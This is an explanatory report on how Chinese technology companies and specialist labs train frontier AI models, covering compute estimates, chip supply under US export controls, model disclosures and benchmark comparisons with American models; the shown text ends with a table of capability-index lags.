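# How large Chinese technology companies train frontier AI models, and what holds them back

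## How frontier models are trained, and who trains them in China

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. At least eleven Chinese companies train models meant to reach that level, from the e-commerce company Alibaba to small specialist labs such as DeepSeek. They are trying to catch up with American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Managers at Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's owner ByteDance, concede that they still lag well behind those two, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). All these companies need data, researchers and computing power (compute), and US export controls target compute.

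### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next after an input. Pre-training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (small units of text or other data, often a word or part of one), and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. The phone and car maker Xiaomi pre-trained one of its models on 27 trillion tokens and then increased, in steps, the amount of text the model can take in at once, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus with hours-long autonomous coding*.

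The resulting model is good at continuing text and not much else, and post-training makes it useful. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Xiaomi first optimised several specialist models for areas such as mathematics, security and tool use, and a single student model then learned from its own attempts under the specialists' guidance. Post-training alone can improve a model considerably. In November 2026 the Beijing lab Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 on the same base model as before. By Zhipu's own figures, coding improved by 50%, which it attributed mainly to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

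Inference means running the finished model for users, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer token by token, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

Each stage needs many chips, but for different reasons. Pre-training is one enormous calculation, which the developer splits among chips that constantly exchange results. Pre-training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Reinforcement learning requires additional computing because the model must generate huge numbers of attempts for the developer to score. Inference needs many chips because the model is often too big for one chip's memory and a popular service has many users at once. But separate groups of chips, even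 in different cities, can serve different users, so inference can run on weaker and more scattered hardware than pre-training can.

Some Chinese companies have built their operations around that difference. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* described firms training models on Nvidia chips in foreign-owned data centres abroad, then running them inside China on chips from Huawei and other local suppliers. A US rule began to restrict the use of rented chips for this training in November 2026. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reported that Tencent's executives responded that Chinese chips should be able to cover inference, but the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

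### How much computing a training run takes

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations, as Epoch AI explains in its model database documentation. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4. Tokens count each time the model is trained on them.

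Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 190 years to do this at full speed, and ten thousand such chips would need about a week.

Chips never reach their peak performance in training, because they spend time waiting for data from their own memory and from each other. The share of peak performance that a run achieves is called its utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. At 40%, the invented run lasts 17 days. At 20%, which a company might get from unfamiliar chips with immature software, it lasts 35 days, or needs twice as many chips to finish in 17. Utilisation therefore matters about as much as the number of chips, and companies disclose it even less often.

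The rule works best for pre-training. It undercounts the computing used in reinforcement learning, much of which goes into generating attempts, and leaves out the trial runs and failures that come before a final run.

The formula specifies "active" parameters because of mixture-of-experts models, which many Chinese developers now favour. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview uses 5% of its parameters for any one token. If the invented model had a trillion parameters in total, a conventional ("dense") model of that size would need 20 times as much compute for the same tokens. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese interest in such designs partly to export controls and more limited finances, which rule out competing on sheer compute.

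Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic, but all trillion parameters still have to be held in memory. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, which fills about seven of Huawei's 144-gigabyte chips before any computation begins. Even so, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which reports more than 280 experiments comparing designs under fixed memory and compute budgets, concludes that mixture-of-experts models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones. The largest model tested had only 5 billion parameters, so frontier developers are extrapolating a long way if they rely on this result.

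### What an AI chip needs

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, sits beside it, and both rest on a base layer that connects them with thousands of very fine wires. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines memory bandwidth as the maximum rate at which data can move between the memory and the compute units. If that rate is too low, a fast logic die spends much of its time idle.

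Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same compute die but different memory bandwidth. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and Huawei intends it for prefill, which needs less. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second and suits work that needs more. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses no HBM, because Huawei cannot get enough of it.

Nvidia and Huawei both design chips but rely on a foundry, a factory that manufactures other companies' designs, to make the logic dies. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which US controls keep from buying the most advanced lithography machines. The foundry determines how many transistors fit into a given area. TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process in mass production.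 The foundry also determines yield, the share of dies that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in its previous chip to about 400 in the 950. Alibaba and Baidu also design chips but face the same bottlenecks, and Epoch AI expects both to compete with Huawei for Chinese-made HBM.

The network connecting the chips also matters. Each of the 72 chips in an Nvidia Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, but only 100 gigabytes per second outside the rack. Huawei's chips are individually weaker, so it joins more of them, with 384 in the system it already sells and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers Huawei closest to Nvidia in large systems, but adds that Huawei has not published measurements showing how well its biggest ones perform.

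Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into multiples of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s, while a million Ascend 950DTs would equal roughly half a million.

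H100-equivalents measure only theoretical arithmetic power. They leave out memory, networks and software, so they can be badly misleading about inference, the work of running a trained model for users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US limits. The H20 had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 for inference. A Chinese company with many H20s could therefore run a very large chatbot despite a low total in H100-equivalents.

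### The companies

Five of the eleven are large technology groups with established businesses. Alibaba publishes the weights (the trained parameters) of most of its Qwen models, so anyone can download and adapt them. According to Brookings, companies that release models openly do so to win users, then charge for services around the model. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed and attracts users through apps. Its chatbot Doubao is the most-used AI app in China, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026). Tencent can offer AI to the more than one billion users of its messaging service WeChat, and Baidu can offer it through its search engine. Huawei differs from the other four because it trains models and also supplies chips to its competitors.

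Meituan and Xiaomi started later, and their main businesses were further from AI. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, likened such entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building their own language models from scratch. Even so, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro became the top-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index in September 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are specialist labs, included here for comparison.

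Gordon lists three sources of chips for Chinese developers: domestic suppliers, chiefly Huawei; overseas data centres; and grey markets for American hardware. Most large companies seem to combine them. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips stockpiled before the export bans. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) found that more labs were trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training. By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their planned 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

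| Company | Main business | Models | Weights | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud | Qwen | Mostly open, some recent ones closed | Nvidia chips rented abroad; its own T-Head chips |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | Seed, Doubao | Mostly closed | Nvidia chips rented abroad; Chinese chips for some models |
| Tencent | WeChat, games | Hunyuan | Some open | Nvidia chips and computing services; Chinese chips for inference |
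| Baidu | Search, cloud | ERNIE | Some open | Nvidia chips; its own Kunlun chips |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, chips | Pangu | Some open | Its own Ascend chips |
| Meituan | Food delivery | LongCat | Open | Chinese chips, maker unnamed |
| Xiaomi | Phones, electric cars | MiMo | Open | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Specialist lab | DeepSeek | Open | Stockpiled Nvidia chips; works with Huawei on Ascend |
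| Moonshot | Specialist lab | Kimi | Open | Unclear |
| Z.ai | Specialist lab | GLM | Mostly open, some recent ones closed at first | Unclear; Chinese chips for an image model |
| MiniMax | Specialist lab | MiniMax | Mostly open | Unclear; Chinese chips for inference |

### Why the evidence is patchy

The last column of the table is the least certain, but it matters most for judging how far these programmes can go. Developers everywhere rarely say which chips they have, and Chinese developers have extra reasons for discretion, since a precise answer might expose a supplier or a landlord to US sanctions. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model card says the whole training run used "AI ASIC superpods", which are large systems of purpose-built AI chips, and took "millions of accelerator-days". The company has also said it used a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan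 says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. But it did not name the chipmaker, as The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* notes, so outsiders can't convert chip-days into FLOP or calculate utilisation. Meituan does disclose active parameters and tokens, so the formula can still be used to estimate total FLOP.

ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also hard to study because they are private companies and don't have to publish accounts. Lists of chip owners don't show who trains on the chips, because so much of the capacity is rented. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks only owners, and the group's separate estimates of chip use by individual developers covered only five American companies when it launched them in autumn 2026.

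Journalists fill some of the gap, often using anonymous sources. The story about Southeast Asian data centres relies on two such sources. The Information cited four when it reported that Alibaba and Baidu had begun training models on chips of their own design, partly in place of Nvidia's. Sophia (2025) relayed that report for Reuters in *Alibaba, Baidu begin using their own chips for training AI models*. Later evidence supports it fairly well for Alibaba. Fourteen months after the report, the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). But Wu was speaking on an earnings call, and Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so the company has a strong reason to praise the chips.

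Outside estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's model database gives a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented figures, a factor of 10 for those that need some assumptions, and a factor of about 31 for speculative ones. ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute from demand in a second article also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the result was very close to an independent estimate from supply. Its author admits to "vibes-based guessing" and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

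So outsiders have to piece together the state of the Chinese programmes from partial records. Model reports and benchmark tests describe the finished products. Company accounts, chip counts and the rules on both sides help show how much compute the firms can get, and sudden changes in access give some idea of how much they depended on it. Engineering papers cover training on Chinese chips, ways to save compute and the use of data, including rivals' outputs. Job advertisements and remarks by staff sometimes reveal what the official documents leave out. For example, Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found that ByteDance has advertised for engineers who know Huawei's Ascend chips and those of Huawei's Chinese rival Cambricon.

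## What the companies' model reports disclose

A Chinese company that releases a large model usually publishes a model card (a page of specifications and test scores) and sometimes a longer technical report. Most of these documents give the model's size, fewer give the number of training tokens, and very few identify the chips used or how long they ran. Outsiders still learn more from them than from the leading American labs. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep even their parameter counts private.

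### Alibaba

Alibaba launched its current flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026. The main body of the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*. Another 328 billion parameters are in lookup tables with entries for short runs of tokens, known as n-grams. The model fetches the entry that matches the last few tokens. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, so these parameters barely affect training compute. However, they make it harder to compare the model's size with others, because the total is 2.4 trillion without the tables and 2.7 trillion with them.

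The previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, came out in August 2026. It also has 2.4 trillion parameters, but 95 billion of them are active. Qwen's model card describes 92 layers, each with 512 experts, of which ten process any given token alongside one that processes every token. Anyone can download and inspect the parameters, but the card omits the number of training tokens, the type of chip and the chip-hours, so readers cannot calculate how much computation the training took.

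Alibaba used to disclose more about its models. In 2025, Alibaba Cloud announced that Qwen3-Max had over a trillion parameters and had trained on 36 trillion tokens, though it didn't disclose how many of those parameters are active for each token. The smaller Qwen3 models trained on about the same amount of text, in 119 languages, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (August 2026) reports the training tokens and FLOP for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next relative to an older Qwen model, without giving either total. The new model has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, plus 51 billion in n-gram tables. The older one has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The new model trained on about a third as many tokens, used about a ninth of the FLOP, and scored higher on eight of fourteen benchmarks. The token and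 FLOP ratios agree with the formula, since 6/17 of the active parameters times a third of the tokens gives a little under an eighth of the FLOP.

The paper is also the best public guide to Qwen4-Max. Deutscher lists four features of the flagship: the n-gram tables, a four-channel shortcut between layers, and two methods for handling long inputs efficiently. All four appear in the August paper under the same or similar names. Alibaba seems to have tried the design on a small open model before scaling it up for the large closed one.

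### ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu

ByteDance discloses the least of the large groups. It launched Seed2.0 in February 2026 without publishing the model's size. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) gives leaderboard positions and lists the products that use the model, including Doubao, China's most-used AI app.

ByteDance disclosed more a year earlier. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Thinking-v1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. In August 2025 the company also released the weights of Seed-OSS, a dense model with 36 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct* (2025). ByteDance said it trained Seed-OSS on 12 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a lot of compute for a side project, but it is little guide to how the company trains its flagship models.

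Tencent has released models quickly and disclosed the size of each. HY 2.0, released in December 2025, had 406 billion parameters, of which 32 billion were active, according to Dataconomy (2025). Hy3 followed in July 2026 with 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. The current flagship, Hy4 preview, was released on 29 August and has 770 billion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*.

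Because Tencent released the weights, outsiders can check the first of those numbers, the parameter count. *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. A common storage format uses two bytes per parameter, so 770 billion parameters would take up 1.54 terabytes. The same check works for Hy3, whose files take up 598 gigabytes against an expected 590. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model such as Qwen4-Max and have to rely on what the company reports. They also can't check the number of training tokens this way, because it can't be determined from the weights.

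Baidu disclosed less about its models as they grew. In June 2025 it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, whose largest version had 424 billion parameters, 47 billion of them active. When it unveiled ERNIE 5.0 that November, it said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters and that less than 3% were active, which means fewer than 72 billion. The newer ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview is presumably much smaller.

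### Huawei and Meituan

Huawei sells AI chips, so it has a commercial reason to describe training runs in detail. In April 2025 it reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its Ascend chips. That is more detail than Alibaba has given about any recent flagship. A month later Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, which it trained on about 6,000 Ascends. This model is more than five times larger than Pangu Ultra but needs less than a third as much arithmetic per token.

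Meituan's LongCat-Flash, from September 2025, has 560 billion parameters and, unusually, varies how many it uses for each token. Easy tokens use as few as 18.6 billion and hard ones up to 31.3 billion, with an average of about 27 billion. Meituan said it trained the model on more than 20 trillion tokens in about 30 days. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a reasoning version in January 2026. Meituan trained the successor, LongCat-2.0, on unnamed Chinese chips.

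### The specialist labs

DeepSeek launched its V4 models in late April 2026, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek still discloses all the inputs for the formula.

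Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger, and *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot announced it on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The company did not say at launch how many parameters are active for each token, but the design allows an estimate. According to the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, the model has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that work on every token. Sixteen is 1.8% of 896, and 1.8% of 2.8 trillion gives roughly 50 billion active parameters.

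That estimate is probably too low, because some parts of a model, such as the attention layers, process every token. The same shortcut gives 47 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-Max, which actually has 95 billion. Kimi K3 therefore probably has between 50 and 100 billion active parameters.

| Developer | Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
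| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion in lookup tables | 71 billion | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Open, text-only version |
| ByteDance | Seed2.0 | February 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Closed |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview | August 2026 | 770 billion | 49 billion | Open |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | 2.4 trillion | Under 72 billion | Closed at launch |
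| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion | 39 billion | Open |
| Meituan | LongCat-Flash | September 2025 | 560 billion | 27 billion on average | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 50–100 billion (estimate) | Open |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Open |

The total parameter counts in the table differ by a factor of five, but the known active counts differ by a factor of less than four. Since early 2025, the companies have mostly grown their models by adding experts, most of which are inactive for any given token. Kimi K2, Moonshot's flagship model of July 2025, had a trillion parameters but only 32 billion active. Headlines about trillion-parameter models therefore exaggerate the growth in training compute.

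### From open flagships to closed ones

*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the closed Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but some of those were closed too. Alibaba had kept its top-tier models closed since late 2025 while releasing the weights of most smaller ones, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model that anyone could download, and Alibaba went back to closed weights one generation later.

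The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max accepts only text, while the paid version also handles images, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Qwen's model card lists other features reserved for paying customers, including built-in tools and a mode that answers without reasoning first.

Alibaba still gives away smaller models. Less than three weeks after launching Qwen4-Max, it released the weights of a much smaller relative, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). That model has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Releasing only the smaller models makes commercial sense. Individual developers can run a 35-billion-parameter model on a good computer, but a 2.4-trillion-parameter model needs about 2,400 gigabytes of memory. An open version of the larger model would mainly benefit rival cloud companies,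 which could host it and undercut Alibaba's own service.

Baidu also moved from open to closed weights between ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.0, and Z.ai has initially withheld the weights of some recent models. Tencent moved in the opposite direction. It presented HY 2.0 as a paid cloud service, then released the weights of both Hy3 and Hy4 preview. Tencent was further behind its competitors, and open weights are a cheap way to get developers to try a model. The shift towards closed flagships is therefore mainly among companies that already have many users.

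Whether a model's weights are open is an unreliable guide to how much its developer discloses about it. Alibaba published the active parameter count of Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed, but withheld the number of training tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights are open.

### Estimating the training compute

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good model to try the formula on, because DeepSeek discloses both inputs:

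6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 6.7 million H100-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. DeepSeek may well have used other chips, and more or fewer of them. Still, any company that can get 10,000 good chips for a month could carry out a run of this size.

The same calculation works for several earlier models:

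| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | 27 billion | 20 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
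| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 10.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The figures for Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Four of the five models from 2024 and 2025 fall between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a narrow range for companies with such different resources. The exception is Pangu Ultra, whose dense design required more compute. It came a year before DeepSeek-V4-Pro and used more compute, but few people would call it the better model.

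The compute DeepSeek used to train its flagship model roughly tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, which is a little over a doubling per year. That is about half the rate Epoch AI estimated for frontier models up to 2024, when their training compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

Compute estimates for the largest Chinese models of 2026 have to assume a token count. If Qwen3.8-Max trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-Max did, it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen4-Max would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the same amount of text, because fewer of its parameters are active. The estimate for Kimi K3 ranges from 1.1 to 2.2 × 10²⁵. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Alibaba might have used far more text than before, or far less, given that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did well on a third of its predecessor's tokens. Still, only a very surprising token count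 would put any of the three models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated from chip time. Meituan reported "millions of accelerator-days" for LongCat-2.0. If that was two million, on chips with a 16-bit peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (about a third of an H100's) and at 30% utilisation, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The estimate rises with chip speed and utilisation. If LongCat-2.0 actually took less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Meituan's chips were either slower than assumed here or idle much of the time.

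### What a figure for the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's report on V3 contains the best-known cost figure in Chinese AI, $5.576 million for training. The company reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. In early 2025 many commentators treated the total as the price of building a frontier model.

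DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are credible. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them to perform 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, within the normal range for large runs. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, which has twice the peak, so utilisation was lower by that standard. If a company with similar 16-bit utilisation reported only a third of its chip-hours, its figures would imply an impossible utilisation.

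But the figure covers only the run that produced the released model. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek calculated the cost of the chips at an hourly rental rate, although it had to buy a whole cluster and keep it between runs.

The Qwen team's August paper describes those earlier experiments in unusual detail. To choose the basic design of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the team trained three versions of a model with 3 billion active parameters, each on 480 billion tokens. By the formula, these took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in total. To decide how much text the model should process before each update to its parameters, the team trained a model with 0.89 billion active parameters at least four times, each time on 4 trillion tokens and with different settings. Those runs took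 at least another 8.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The final run might have taken about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, if "a third as many tokens" means a third of 36 trillion. On that assumption, these two sets of tests alone used about a quarter as much compute as the final run. The team also tried nine placements for the n-gram tables, several table sizes, and many versions of the shortcut between layers. In stress tests, it set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to four times the best value to see whether training would break down.

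Some of that work failed. To reduce memory traffic, the team tried letting each part of the model read only two of its four shortcut channels. Pre-training results hardly changed, but quality dropped clearly after post-training, and the team gave up the idea. Another variant, which left out the usual information about each token's position, also looked fine in pre-training but often failed to stop writing after post-training. In both cases, the team had to run post-training to discover the problem.

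However, the cost of these experiments should not all be counted toward Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because Alibaba used the same design in Qwen4-Max. The final run for Qwen4-Max was probably more than 30 times larger, and the experiments are negligible by comparison. How much research to count toward a model depends on how many later models benefit from it, which is one reason companies leave research out of the cost of any single model.

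The reports also omit failed and interrupted runs. When training becomes unstable, the model's error suddenly jumps, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat days of work. Moonshot reported that no such jump occurred while Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the Qwen team reported the same for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. If so, these final runs wasted little work. But developers have less reason to write about runs they abandoned, so the published record probably makes training look smoother than it is.

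Post-training is a growing part of what the formula misses. For V4, DeepSeek trained several specialist models and then a single student model, much as Xiaomi did. Moonshot did something similar for Kimi K3 with nine specialists, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on its technical report. Users see only the final model. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, so leaving it out made almost no difference. With this many specialists, leaving it out could make a substantial difference.

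### The gap with American models

The leading American labs don't publish the number of active parameters or training tokens for their flagship models, so any comparison relies on outside estimates, and the best estimates are for older models. In its model database, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight dense model from 2024, to calculate its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

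DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training therefore used less than half as much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier, a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 and about a fiftieth as much as Grok 4. If the guess of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen3.8-Max is right, that model used as much compute as GPT-4 and about 1/24 as much as Grok 4.

The comparison with Grok 4 overstates the gap somewhat. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 includes reinforcement learning, for which xAI used a lot of compute, whereas the Chinese figures cover only pre-training. xAI also relied on scale more than its competitors did. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

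However, Grok 4 is well over a year old, and the American flagships of late 2026 are probably larger. The evidence is mostly hints about their size, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) collected in July 2026. A remark by the head of the coding company Cursor implied that some Claude Opus and GPT models had around 1.5 trillion parameters. Estimates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were closer to 3 trillion, and Anthropic's Mythos was rumoured to have 10 trillion. If these figures are roughly right, the largest Chinese models have reached the size of the American models on general sale in mid-2026, but not of the biggest ones American labs had built. Rumours of total size are weak evidence about training compute because they don't include the number of active parameters or training tokens.

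The largest known Chinese training runs are probably at least ten times smaller than the largest American ones, and possibly fifty times or more. The tenfold estimate is fairly safe because it rests on disclosed figures for DeepSeek and active parameter counts for Alibaba, and only an implausible amount of training text would close the gap. The fiftyfold estimate is less certain because it depends on American runs that outsiders know very little about.

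Developers keep finding ways to get more from each FLOP, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute need not be ten times worse. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula, a quarter less than DeepSeek-V3 did in 2024. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, its pre-trained version beat that of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks. Such gains explain how a company can remain competitive with much smaller training runs than its rivals. They are less useful for overtaking them, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs can apply them with many times the compute while keeping their own improvements secret.

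## How Chinese models score against American ones

On broad tests, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average, despite much smaller training runs. They match American models on some narrower tests and fall far behind on others. Disagreement over which tests to trust intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

### Turning scores into months

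Analysts express the gap in months by looking up when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach today's best American score, and estimating it requires a forecast.

Single benchmarks are a poor basis for either calculation, because most become too easy within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method similar to one from exam statistics. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

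expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 155 would score 73% and a model at 160 would score 88%. A statistical fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known results, so a model can get an index score without taking every test.

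On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found, using data through December 2025, that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag for newer models can be worked out from scores that Epoch AI published in August 2026. The score for Kimi K3 is unofficial; scaling01 calculated it from early results.

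| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 6.9 |
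| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 (unofficial) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 5.3 |

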